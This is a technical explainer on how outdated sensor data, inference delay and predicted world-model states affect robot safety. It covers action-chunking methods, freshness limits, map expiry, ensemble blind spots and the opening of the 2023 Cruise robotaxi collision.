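The robot's fallback also depends on fresh data. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, an uncorrected lean grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds once the robot is toppling. The robot can therefore stand still when its estimate of a person's position is outdated, but it needs a current estimate of its own tilt to stay upright. Kneeling or sitting down would give it a stable posture, closer to what self-driving car developers call a minimal risk condition. That takes time and clear floor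 space, so the robot should begin while its balance sensors still agree.

Needless stops are also more dangerous for a balancing robot than for a fixed arm. Detecting a person who isn't there interrupts a fixed arm's work for a few seconds, but it could make a balancing robot fall if it triggers a power cut. Designers should therefore reserve power cuts for when continued movement would be worse than a fall.

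According to the ISO proposal, ISO 25785-1 is needed because the standard for driverless trucks excludes actively balanced robots and ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) listing, *ISO/WD 25785-1*, shows a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 the project had reached the committee stage, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a draft under consultation. The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces closed to the public. ISO plans a separate second part on installing them, so even a finished Part 1 would leave the design of a shared workspace to a later standard.

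## Robot policies that act on old camera images

An industrial arm's controller can compute a new command every few milliseconds. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, often needs tens or hundreds of milliseconds. To keep the robot moving in the meantime, the model produces action chunks, each a sequence of movements based on one observation.

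### Why the model works in chunks

Many of these robots need a command every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a model with 3 billion parameters that takes 46 milliseconds on a fast consumer graphics card just to process its inputs. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip even after other researchers had optimised it. Neither model could keep up if it computed one command at a time. A chunk of 50 commands lasts one second, which gives the model time to compute the next chunk.

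Chunks also keep the robot to one plan. People demonstrating a task may pass an obstacle on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, and a model trained on both may switch between the two routes if it replans too often. Robots therefore commonly execute about half of each chunk before moving to a newer one.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot stops and waits for each new chunk. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, calculate how slowly such a robot may react. If something changes just after the camera takes an image, the robot finishes the current computation, executes the resulting movements and computes again before its behaviour reflects the change:

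longest reaction = execution time + 2 × inference time

Inference time is how long the model takes to compute a chunk. With 500 milliseconds of movement and an inference time of 32.3 milliseconds, the longest reaction time is about 565 milliseconds. A robot that computes new chunks continuously while it moves can cut this to two inference times, or about 65 milliseconds. This method, called asynchronous inference, also removes the pauses, but every chunk is already old when the robot starts to use it.

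### Counting the delay

Researchers measure this delay in control steps:

delay = inference time ÷ control period, rounded down

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applies the formula to published estimates for π0 at 50 commands a second. The last column adds how far an object moving at 0.3 metres per second travels in that time:

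| Where the model runs | Inference and network | Delay | Object moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 step | 0.9 cm |
| Robot's own computer | 52.6 ms | 2 steps | 1.6 cm |
| Nearby server over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 steps | 2.2 cm |
| Slow cloud over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 steps | 8.2 cm |

An 8-centimetre error is enough to make a robot miss a cup. Most earlier studies tested delays of only up to four steps, or 80 milliseconds, so they did not cover the longer delays of a slow cloud service.

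The estimates are calculated from what the chips can achieve, and real software may be much slower. Tang and colleagues measured 32.3 milliseconds for a related model, π0.5, on an RTX 4090 graphics card, using one camera image and heavily optimised software. On the same type of card, *RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured 273 milliseconds with ordinary software. A robot that doesn't use a network can therefore have as long a delay as one with a slow cloud connection.

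The image behind a movement is at least as old as the delay. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, point out that its age grows as the robot works through the chunk, up to the delay plus the number of steps executed. With a delay of 5 steps and 25 steps executed from each chunk, the image is 100 milliseconds old at the start and up to 600 at the end. In 600 milliseconds, the object moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel 18 centimetres. Camera exposure and the motors' response time add to both ages.

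### Three separate problems

Agouzoul distinguishes three ways asynchronous chunks go wrong, one of which is a jump between chunks. In an example from Black and colleagues, an arm's current chunk goes over an obstacle, but the next chunk, ready seven steps later, goes under it. Switching chunks would jerk the arm from one path to the other. Averaging the two paths makes the change gentler but can steer the arm towards the obstacle.

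The policy also plans from an old image. If the robot is reaching for a cup on a conveyor belt, even a smooth new chunk of actions sends it to where the cup was when the camera took the image.

The last problem is that the robot does not correct its movements while a chunk runs. If the cup slips out of the gripper on the second movement, the robot still makes the remaining movements as if it were holding the cup. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other two.

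### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking to prevent the jump. It works with models that start from random numbers and refine them in several passes into a chunk of movements:

1. While the robot executes the current chunk, the model starts to compute the next one from the newest image.
2. The program forecasts the delay from recent delays. If it expects four steps, the robot will execute four more actions from the old chunk in any case.
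3. The program sets those four actions as the start of the new chunk. In each refinement pass, it pushes the rest of the new chunk towards a continuation that fits them.
4. It also pushes later actions towards the old chunk wherever the two overlap, but more weakly the further ahead they are.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips its first four actions and continues with the fifth.

In the study's illustration, a chunk has 16 actions and the robot executes five before the next computation starts. In the new chunk, the first four actions are fixed, the next seven loosely follow the old plan and the last five are free. The method needs no retraining. Black and colleagues tested it on six two-handed tasks with physical robots, including lighting a match, and report that it worked despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

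The forecast in the second step can be wrong. *RynnBrain 1.1* (2026), which describes a robot model with 32-action chunks, uses the average of the last ten inference times as its forecast. Roughly half of all computations take longer than the average, so the robot will often execute a few more old actions than the new chunk allows for. The weaker push on later actions makes these errors less abrupt.

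Making a new chunk match the actions the robot has already committed to takes extra computation, which lengthens the delay it is meant to hide. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training. For each example, they pick a random delay, give the model the correct actions for the steps within that delay, and train it to predict only the actions that follow. The trained model takes the robot's committed actions as input and continues from them directly.

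In simulation, the training-time version did better than the original at delays of two steps or more. On physical robots that folded boxes and made espresso, the two performed about equally, and both were faster than having the robot wait for each chunk. Inference took an average of 108 milliseconds with the training-time version and 135 milliseconds with the original.

The new version accounts only for the actions the robot is certain to execute, and its designers must choose the range of delays in advance. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores some of the original's flexibility by also training the model to follow the old plan loosely for a few steps after those actions.

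### Updating the robot's position: VLASH

Both versions of real-time chunking make movements smooth, but the image stays as old as before. VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, updates the part of the observation that the controller can calculate. The robot's position when the new chunk starts depends on its present position and on the actions it will execute in the meantime, which the controller already has:

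future position = present position + remaining actions

If a gripper is at 40 centimetres and will make two more movements of 1 centimetre each, VLASH gives the model the latest image with a position of 42 centimetres, so the model plans from where the gripper will be.

Tang and colleagues found that existing models made too little use of the robot's position for this to work without retraining. They retrained the models by pairing each image with positions and correct actions from several later moments. Because the same image now had different correct actions, the models had to use the position to choose between them.

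### Correcting each action: A2C2

A2C2, by Sendai and colleagues, deals with the lack of correction. The large model computes chunks as usual, and a much smaller network runs at every control step. It takes the newest image, the planned action, that action's place in the chunk and some of the large model's internal data. Its output is a small correction:

executed action = planned action + correction

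To train the small network, the researchers run the large model on recorded demonstrations and compare each planned action with what the human demonstrator did. The small network learns to predict the difference. In a simulated tabletop benchmark, adding the small network raised the success rate from 64 to 84 per cent when the delay was 10 steps and the robot executed 40 steps from each chunk of actions. The small network had 32 million parameters, and the large model had 450 million.

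### The four methods compared

Earlier tests of these methods used different software and models, so their results were hard to compare. Agouzoul implemented all four in common software and tested them on two simulated benchmarks. Kinetix has fast two-dimensional tasks such as catching and balancing. Agouzoul used ten of them, with 2,048 attempts per task and setting, chunks of 16 or 30 actions, and delays of up to 15 steps. In LIBERO, a robot arm moves household objects on a table. Agouzoul used 40 tasks there, with ten attempts each, chunks of 50 actions, and delays of up to 20 steps.

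On Kinetix, A2C2 performed best at nearly every delay. With 16-action chunks and a delay of eight steps, it still succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts, compared with fewer than 40 per cent without any remedy. With 30-action chunks and long delays, the original real-time chunking was barely better than no remedy, but its training-time version still performed well.

The results on LIBERO were different:

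| Method | Success with no delay | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking, original | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, trained on delays up to 8 | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 16 | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Each LIBERO figure comes from 400 attempts, so chance can shift it by about 5 points either way. The difference between A2C2 and VLASH at 20 steps is therefore too small to rank them, but both are clearly ahead of the others.

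On LIBERO, Agouzoul gave VLASH the true future robot states from the recorded demonstrations, which a real robot wouldn't have. LIBERO's actions are velocities and its robot states are positions, so the program couldn't simply add them to estimate future states. Agouzoul followed VLASH's own code in doing this and calls the result an upper limit. A similar shortcut on Kinetix made little difference, but this is weak evidence for LIBERO because the benchmarks are so different.

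Agouzoul also attributes the change in ranking to LIBERO's longer chunks, which may put both versions of real-time chunking at a disadvantage. The scenes probably matter too, since Tang and colleagues note that LIBERO's surroundings change slowly. If only the robot moves, an old image is wrong mainly about the robot's position, so supplying the true position removes most of the error.

It is harder to explain why the original real-time chunking leads at zero delay, when it has no delay to compensate for. Agouzoul reports executing 50 steps from each chunk but lists a minimum of 10 for this method. If the robot recomputed its chunks more often with this method than with the others, newer images could explain the lead.

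The methods also differ in how much computation they need. On an older graphics card, the unmodified model took 405 milliseconds per chunk on LIBERO and the original real-time chunking took 470. At 50 commands a second, that is a delay of 23 steps instead of 20. The table compares all methods at the same delay, which gives the original real-time chunking an advantage. The training-time version took no longer than the unmodified model. A2C2's small network took 7 milliseconds per correction, which fits within a control step, but running it 50 times per chunk raised total computation by 75 per cent.

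VLASH adds almost no computation while the robot runs, but it needs retraining for the right range of delays. On Kinetix, training it on delays of up to 15 steps instead of 4 raised its score at long delays but lowered it by nearly 10 points at short ones. This is a disadvantage on a wireless network, where the delay changes from moment to moment. Agouzoul held the delay constant in every run and used no physical robots, so the comparison doesn't show how any of the four methods performs when the delay varies.

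### Tests on physical robots

Chen and colleagues reported such a test in September 2026. Their own method, RAVEL, keeps a queue of future actions at different stages of refinement. At every step it refines the whole queue once, sends the first action to the arm and adds an unrefined action to the end. The slow part of the model, which interprets images and instructions, runs separately. The fast part uses the slow part's latest result and takes the age of that result as an input.

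A robot arm had to return table-tennis balls from a launcher and grasp a cube on a moving conveyor belt, with 20 trials per method and task:

| Method | Table tennis | Conveyor | Median image age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for each chunk | 0% | 0% | 309 ms |
| Asynchronous, no remedy | 5% | 20% | 236 ms |
| Real-time chunking, original | 0% | 0% | 465 ms |
| VLASH | 25% | 90% | 244 ms |
| RAVEL | 75% | 95% | 118 ms |

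Real-time chunking failed every trial in Chen and colleagues' tests. Its extra computation meant that it acted on the oldest images, and moving smoothly didn't help once the cube had gone past. Black and colleagues had used the method successfully on physical robots, but their tasks needed precision more than quick reactions.

VLASH did far better on the conveyor than the robot with no remedy, although their images were about equally old. Part of the gain may come from training, because VLASH and RAVEL both received 10,000 additional training steps on the task. VLASH also hit 11 of 20 balls in Tang and colleagues' table-tennis test, where every other method missed all 20. In both studies, the developers of the winning method ran the comparison, and a 5-point difference in the table represents a single trial.

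The ages in the table cover the time from when the model receives an image to when it sends the action. They exclude the time the camera takes to expose and deliver the image and the time the arm takes to respond, so the true ages are higher.

*Acting While Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of A2C2 on six tasks and two arms, with ten trials each. A2C2 succeeded in only 40 per cent of trials. SmolVLA, which Sendai and colleagues had used as A2C2's base model on the tabletop benchmark, succeeded in 65 per cent without A2C2. Yan and colleagues included both only as reference points for their own method, which scored 93 per cent with a different model. The result makes A2C2's lead in simulation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the corrections did harm.

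Chen and colleagues tested how much RAVEL depends on knowing an image's correct age. In a simulation with moving objects, they compared it with a version that counted the age from when the slow part finished its computation, rather than from when the camera took the image. Success fell from 45 to 17 per cent because the altered version planned for the wrong moment. Timestamping an image when it arrives is the same mistake.

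### A person who moves after the image

VLASH calculates the robot's future position, but the paper acknowledges that the future surroundings remain unknown. A person's hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 44 centimetres during the slow cloud connection's 273-millisecond delay. VLASH would plan from the correct gripper position but place the hand 44 centimetres from where it is.

Tasks like the conveyor hide this weakness because the belt moves steadily, so a model trained on many examples can learn how far the cube will travel during a typical delay. That training doesn't let it predict when a particular person will reach for the same object.

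Real-time chunking can slow a robot's response to an obstacle. If the newest image shows a hand in the path of the old chunk, the robot still executes the fixed actions, and the method pushes the next few towards the old path. A stronger push makes the movement smoother but makes it harder for the robot to turn aside. Designers could switch the push off when an obstacle appears, but the arm would jerk near the person. Braking along the old path may be safer.

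A2C2 can react to the hand within a step or two because it uses the newest image, but any error in that image also affects its actions. Suppose a robot takes an image at every control step and starts a new chunk every 25 steps, and glare corrupts one image. A robot without corrections has a 1 in 25 chance of using that image, but if it does, the error affects all 25 actions in the chunk. A2C2's small network uses every image, so the error always affects one action, but the next good image can correct it. On average, the error affects one action in both cases.

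The two designs differ more when the false picture lasts, as with a dirty lens or a spoofed camera. A2C2 starts acting on the false picture at once, while a robot without corrections continues for up to half a second with the chunk based on the last good image. That could be long enough for another sensor to reveal the error.

Sendai and colleagues describe no gate for the corrections. A designer could add one by rejecting any correction above a set size, but the corrections have to be large to be useful. If the actions are target positions, following an object moving at 0.3 metres per second after a 273-millisecond delay requires an 8-centimetre correction. A 2-centimetre limit would block many false corrections, but it would also prevent the robot from catching the object. Comparing the image with touch or depth readings would better distinguish false corrections from useful ones.

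### Does any robot refuse an image that is too old?

None of the four methods sets a maximum age for the images a robot acts on. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 a second can't continue for more than a second after the image, but that is still far too long near people. The arm and person in the earlier example, approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second, would get 2.6 metres closer in that time.

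Chen and colleagues describe something closer to a freshness limit for their simulation with moving objects. If four control steps (160 milliseconds) pass after an image before the computation based on it is complete, the program abandons the computation and discards any actions it hasn't yet released. The robot still carries out actions already released, and if none are left, it holds the previous command. Between 2.5 and 11.4 per cent of computations exceeded this limit, depending on the version.

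The computation's schedule sets this limit, regardless of how close anything is to the arm. The limit doesn't cancel actions that have already been released, even when a newer image contradicts them. In that simulation the held command is a target position, so the arm comes to rest, but an arm holding one of LIBERO's velocity commands would keep moving.

Other methods shorten a chunk for reasons besides the image's age. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The robot executes fewer of the planned actions when they stop drawing clearly on the image. *StreamingVLA* (2026) lets the robot take its next image before it has finished a chunk, unless the remaining actions will change the scene a lot. Both are sensible ways to decide when to wait for a new image, but neither can detect a person who arrives after the image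 is taken. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, outdated scene information may similarly mislead the robot until the next scheduled update.

A true freshness limit would need a check outside the model. Each action would carry a timestamp showing when its source image was taken, and the arm's controller would compare the image's age with the limit for the current distance and speed. For an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second with a person 1.5 metres away, that limit was 258 milliseconds. In a chunk of 25 actions based on an image 100 to 600 milliseconds old, at most the first eight would be within the limit, even ignoring the arm's own response time. The controller would have to slow the arm for the rest, or the model would have to produce chunks about three times as often.

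Designers can protect people with a separate laser scanner that stops the arm directly. The model can then use older images without endangering anyone, because the scanner's data determines when the arm must stop. The age limit for the model's images can instead depend on the problems a late movement would cause, such as a missed grasp or a spilled drink. This works for fixed arms that can safely stop at any time. A robot that is carrying hot coffee or holding a door for someone needs a fallback other than stopping, and the scanner can't provide one.

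## Learned world models and stored maps: when a prediction is no longer evidence

A policy that works in action chunks still starts each chunk from a real image. A robot with a learned world model can continue without one, because the model can predict the current image from its last state and the robot's movements since then. For a short time, that prediction is useful evidence about the surroundings. But it contains no new observations of them, and it looks much the same half a minute after the last real image as it does after half a second.

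### How the model carries its state forward

A learned world model is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict how the surroundings respond to a machine's actions. One widely used family is Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Its third version, DreamerV3, keeps a hidden state, a compact internal summary with two parts: *h* stands for the history so far and *z* for the present moment. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, give the equations, which amount to this cycle:

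1. The model updates *h* from the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the robot's last action.
2. From *h* alone, it predicts a probability distribution for *z*, written *p*(*z* | *h*).
3. When the sensor data *x* arrive, it computes a corrected distribution, *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*).
4. The policy chooses an action from *h* and a *z* drawn from the corrected distribution.

A Kalman filter alternates between prediction and correction in the same way, but with fixed formulas instead of trained networks. The gap between the two distributions is called surprise. For two bell curves of equal width it is:

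surprise = (distance between their centres)² ÷ (2 × variance)

Suppose the model expects a door 4.0 metres ahead, with a variance of 0.04 square metres. The surprise is 0.125 if the sensor data move the estimate to 4.1 metres, and 12.5 if they move it to 3.0 metres.

When no sensor data arrive, the model skips the third step. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes how the model then draws *z* from its own prediction and feeds the result into the next cycle. Developers use this mode deliberately to train a policy on generated experience instead of on a real robot. Training the world model pushes its predicted distribution towards the corrected one, so the generated states resemble observed ones, and the network can turn them into ordinary-looking images. The policy receives the same kind of input with or without sensor data. Surprise can't give a warning when data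 are missing, because there is no corrected distribution to compare with the prediction.

### How long a prediction lasts

Suppose the model predicts that a person will keep walking at the same speed, but the person accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. The error is:

error = ½ × acceleration × time²

That is 0.5 metres after one second, 2 metres after two and 4.5 metres after three. A better model might predict more accurately on average, but if the person decided to speed up after the last image, that image may contain no sign of it.

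Solving for time gives an expiry time for the prediction:

longest time = √(2 × tolerated error ÷ acceleration)

A robot passing the person with half a metre to spare can use the prediction for one second, while one handing over a tool with a tolerance of 10 centimetres can use it for about 0.45 seconds.

Doors and pallets don't drift like this. They stay where they are until someone moves them, and then the stored position is completely wrong. For such objects, the designer can limit the chance of a change since the last observation. If changes happen at random and the accepted chance is small, then:

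longest time ≈ accepted chance × average time between changes

| Object | Assumed time between changes | Limit for a 1% chance | Limit for a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Pallet | 8 hours | 4.8 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Shelf | 1 year | 3.7 days | 9 hours |
| Wall | 30 years | 110 days | 11 days |

No single expiry time suits the whole map. A six-second limit would have the robot repeatedly discarding the walls from its map, while with a 110-day limit it would drive into closed doors. The right limit also depends on the action. A robot planning a route can accept a fair chance that a door has closed, since it can turn back, but it should check again before driving through at speed. Designers therefore have to set an expiry time for each combination of object and action.

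The object's class can also be wrong. A robot may map a person sitting still on a crate as part of the crate and apply a freshness limit of several minutes. Giving every unidentified object the limit for a person avoids this, but makes the robot stop and check objects again more often.

### Cutting off a robot's cameras

In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicted images can replace a lost camera. They ran two existing robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 18 kitchen tasks in 900 simulated scenes. With every camera working, π0.5 solved 362 scenes and GR00T solved 405. They then repeated each solved scene and cut off some or all cameras after 30, 45 or 60 per cent of the time the policy had needed.

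Their remedy, MINT, first trains the policy for 30,000 more steps with some camera views missing. During operation, a world model then generates images to replace those from lost third-person cameras, which are fixed to the robot's base and show the whole workspace. The model also predicts the image from the wrist camera, which still works, and the program compares that prediction with the real image. If the two differ too much, or if one of three other checks fails, the program stops using the generated images for the rest of the attempt. One of those checks limits how far ahead the prediction may run, so it acts as a freshness limit. If the wrist camera or every camera fails, MINT uses a simpler method that extends the motion between the last two images.

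The table gives the share of previously solved pick-and-place scenes that each policy still solved after losing cameras at the 30 per cent point, averaged over tasks:

| Lost view | GR00T | GR00T with MINT | π0.5 | π0.5 with MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 16% | 42% | 6% | 3% |
| Third-person | 17% | 62% | 24% | 57% |
| All | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

When the robot lost its third-person views early, MINT raised GR00T's score across all tasks from about 24 to 52 per cent. Much of that gain came from the extra training, and the generated images account for 10.5 of the 28 points. The predictions helped most when the robot still had a working camera to check and correct them, and they added nothing when every camera failed.

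That check covers only what the wrist camera can see. If someone reaches in from the far side of the table, the generated view may omit them while the wrist prediction remains accurate.

The test was also easier than many real failures, because the software identified the missing camera to the policy. A frozen camera keeps delivering images that look valid. Jiang and colleagues' software can simulate frozen and delayed images, but their official score doesn't include those cases.

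The team also ran MINT on a physical robot, an AgiBot G2, with four tabletop tasks. MINT did better than the unmodified policy in every camera-loss condition, but the team ran only ten trials per task and condition.

### Planning without looking

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) removed observations altogether. Their planner received one image at the start of a simulated manipulation task and then worked only from its own predictions. The baseline was the same planner with a new observation after every step. Each version made 20 attempts at each of 16 tasks:

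| Steps predicted ahead | First image only | New observation each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 52% |

Working without observations lowered success by 7 points with short predictions and 16 with long ones. But most of the failures with short predictions occurred because the planner chose actions whose predicted result looked most like the goal, and the goal usually lay far beyond the five steps it predicted. Fresh data can't fix a plan that is too short. Even when the researchers replaced the world model with the exact simulator, success fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five to twenty steps ahead.

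Alrasheed and colleagues also analysed 2,958 recorded episodes from a physical robot arm. Their models reliably ranked the recorded actions above random ones only when the target was at most five recorded steps ahead, and some couldn't do so at any distance. The models didn't control the arm in this test.

Together, these results provide little evidence about physical robots. *World Models* (2026), a survey, also describes DayDreamer, an earlier system that learned on physical wheeled, four-legged and arm robots despite noise and delays. However, ordinary delays are a milder test than losing a camera mid-task.

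### Is the sensor wrong, or has the world changed?

A robot that still receives data can use surprise to decide which data to reject. Zollicoffer and colleagues tried this in simulated driving with several sensors. Their program searches for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. With up to five sensors failing and at least one always working, this method generally kept the highest scores, while the same model without it often fell to zero or below.

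Delay was harder to handle. When the researchers made sensors repeat old images for several steps, every method did worse, and scores fell almost steadily as the delay grew. The least-surprise method's scores stayed positive, however.

For a car with one camera, the team instead tested how well the network could reproduce each image. The program rejects an image if the error is more than five standard deviations from the normal average, then runs on predictions, which gradually drift from the true state. When an image passes the test again, the program resets its history to fit that image. The Airbus software on Qantas Flight 72 also ended its hold by accepting a single new sample, and a false image that passes could mislead the car in a similar way.

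The single-camera test deliberately leaves out the history *h*, so it measures whether an image looks normal, not whether it fits the present moment. A sharp image from three seconds ago should therefore pass. The team tested this version against five kinds of image damage, such as glare and blocked areas, but not against delay.

Including the history would catch more old images but would also reject some true ones. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), researchers hit a flying drone with a broomstick. The gap between the world model's predictions and the drone's measurements jumped at the blow and returned to its earlier level once the drone had rebalanced. The error was in the predictions, so a controller that rejected surprising measurements would have failed to respond to the blow.

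Choosing the least surprising sensors carries the same risk. Suppose a camera has frozen on an image of an empty road, and the lidar detects a person who has just stepped out. The frozen image matches the prediction better, so the program might drop the lidar. As with two conflicting sensors, a mismatch between the prediction and a sensor doesn't show which is wrong. Slowing down gives the controller time to consult a source that depends on neither.

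### How a false observation stays in memory

A sensor error may last two seconds and its trace in a map much longer. Many robots divide the floor into small squares and store the odds that each is occupied. Suppose every image that shows an obstacle multiplies the odds by 3, and every image that shows clear floor divides them by 3. A reflection then produces a false obstacle in 20 images in a row. Starting from even odds, the map reaches:

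3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to 1

After the reflection disappears, the map needs 20 clear images to return to even odds. It may never get them if the planner now avoids that aisle. The calculation treats the images as 20 independent pieces of evidence, although they share a common cause.

Capping the odds at 27 to 1 would let three clear images undo the mistake. It would also let three bad images erase a real shelf, so the cap should be higher for walls and shelves than for objects that people often move.

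Predictions can also enter memory. *AWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that generates views of areas its cameras can't see well, stores them in a lasting memory and uses them alongside live images. This made the robot more reliable when something blocked its view. The paper leaves for future work how to refresh the memory after large changes, so a stored view may still show a cup that someone has since taken away.

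Storing a prediction can also make old evidence look new. Suppose a camera measures a chair's position at 9:00. At 9:10, the world model predicts that the chair is still there, and the program stores that prediction with the time 9:10. At 9:11, the planner reads an entry that appears one minute old, although the evidence behind it is 11 minutes old. If the planner treats the original image and the stored prediction as two sources, it also uses the same observation twice.

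The error becomes harder to remove once it enters training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of attacks and defences, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, that false feedback can teach a robot that a slipping object is stable or that it is allowed to cross a restricted area. A contaminated world model can also generate many faulty training examples for other robots that never encountered the original error. Deleting the false entry from the first robot's map would not correct what the other robots had learned.

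False observations can also spread through shared maps. Feng and colleagues place driving maps and fleet data in a cloud layer that exchanges data with the vehicles. If that layer accepts one car's false observation without confirming it, every car that downloads the map receives the error.

### Proposed defences and tested ones

In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend that every stored memory carry a source tag and an expiry date, and that programs check new entries for consistency with the rest. They would keep execution logs, human corrections, simulated data and validated records apart until someone has checked them. They also want safety checks to cover the whole candidate trajectory, the sequence of movements the robot is about to make, not only the next action. They base these proposals on other people's research, and don't test them or suggest how long any entry should last.

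A source tag could record whether a sensor measured the value, a model predicted it or a person entered it. A prediction would keep the time of the oldest measurement it depends on. The chair in the example would still be timestamped 9:00, so the planner could apply the expiry time for chairs.

Two of the experiments above provide partial support. MINT's withdrawal rule is a form of expiry, although Jiang and colleagues didn't measure how much it contributed on its own. Alrasheed and colleagues tested trajectory selection by having the robot policy π0 propose eight movement sequences at each step while a world model picked the best. Success rose from 65 to 77 per cent over the 16 tasks. An untrained world model produced worse results than π0 alone, so the gain came from prediction. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model.

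That experiment measured how often the robot completed its task, not how often it avoided harm, and it didn't test the world model with a false picture of its surroundings. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an adversarial sticker near a glass door corrupts a robot's picture of the room. The world model then predicts three seconds of clear movement, and the safety check approves a path into the door. Runtime filters, which block dangerous commands, can fail in the same way if they rely on the same picture.

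The survey proposes measuring how often a check predicts that an action is safe when it is actually unsafe. This requires a record of each prediction, the decision and the actual outcome. Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that includes such a record. A task success rate can't replace this measure, because a robot may finish its task after nearly hitting someone.

### When several models agree and are wrong

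Another common proposal is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models that predict the same quantity. If their predictions disagree, the controller treats the prediction as uncertain. *World Models* lists RWM-U, a system that carries this kind of uncertainty through each step of a prediction, so small uncertainties at the start can grow into a clear warning later.

Suppose five separately trained models last received an image two seconds ago, when a person was walking near the robot. They now predict distances to the person between 1.2 and 4.3 metres. This wide range is a good reason to stop using the prediction. Disagreement is most useful when the scene could develop in several ways or differs from the training data, because the models then tend to give different answers.

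Now suppose the camera has frozen on an image of the person standing 3 metres away. All five models receive this image and predict distances between 2.95 and 3.05 metres, but the person has since walked to within 1 metre. The models differ by only 10 centimetres, yet all of them are wrong by about 2 metres.

The arithmetic explains why. Each model's error has two parts:

error = shared error + the model's own error

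Subtracting one model's prediction from another's cancels any error they share, so the disagreement reflects only each model's separate errors. Adding more models doesn't help if they all receive the same old image or learned from the same contaminated data. Comparing two airflow sensors fails for the same reason when both are frozen at the same angle. Liu and colleagues add that an attacker could target the confidence estimate, making a model report certainty in situations its training didn't cover.

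When models share an old image, the controller can add a separate allowance for uncertainty based on the image's age. If the last image is one second old and the person could accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, the controller adds at least 0.5 metres of uncertainty, even if the models agree to within 10 centimetres. This depends on correct timestamps and fails if a camera stamps a frozen image with the current time, so the controller also needs a frozen-value test like the one for airflow sensors.

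Designers can also give the models different inputs, such as camera images to one and lidar data to another, so that a frozen camera makes them disagree. Each model would have less information, so the robot would slow down more often, which is a reasonable tradeoff near people.

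## Robotaxi fallbacks: Cruise in 2023, Waymo and Zoox in 2025 and 2026

When a robot's estimate of its surroundings may be wrong, it can slow down and check again. If a driverless taxi still can't continue, it has to stop without a driver on board to choose where. Developers call the state it must reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the name overstates the requirement. The industry document that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, even if that risk isn't the lowest possible.

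A car in difficulty has four main options, and each depends on different information:

| Fallback | What the car must still know | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving | Driving into the hazard |
| Pull over | Lanes, free space, people and vehicles nearby | Hitting someone on the way |
| Stop in its lane | Its own speed and the course of the lane | A collision from behind, blocked traffic |
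| Ask a remote worker | Whether it can wait safely where it is | A late or wrong answer |

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ranked its fallbacks so that the less driving ability a car had left, the simpler its manoeuvre. A car with a minor fault finished its shift or current trip, and one with a more serious fault pulled over. A car that had lost part of its main driving program slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If the whole program was lost, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

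This ranking covered malfunctions, but a separate program determined the response to a collision. On 2 October 2023, that program made the car pull over with a pedestrian underneath it.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise (2024) published two investigations of the accident, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. That evening, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

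| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The program starts to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
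| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over | Rising to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 6 metres farther on | 0 |

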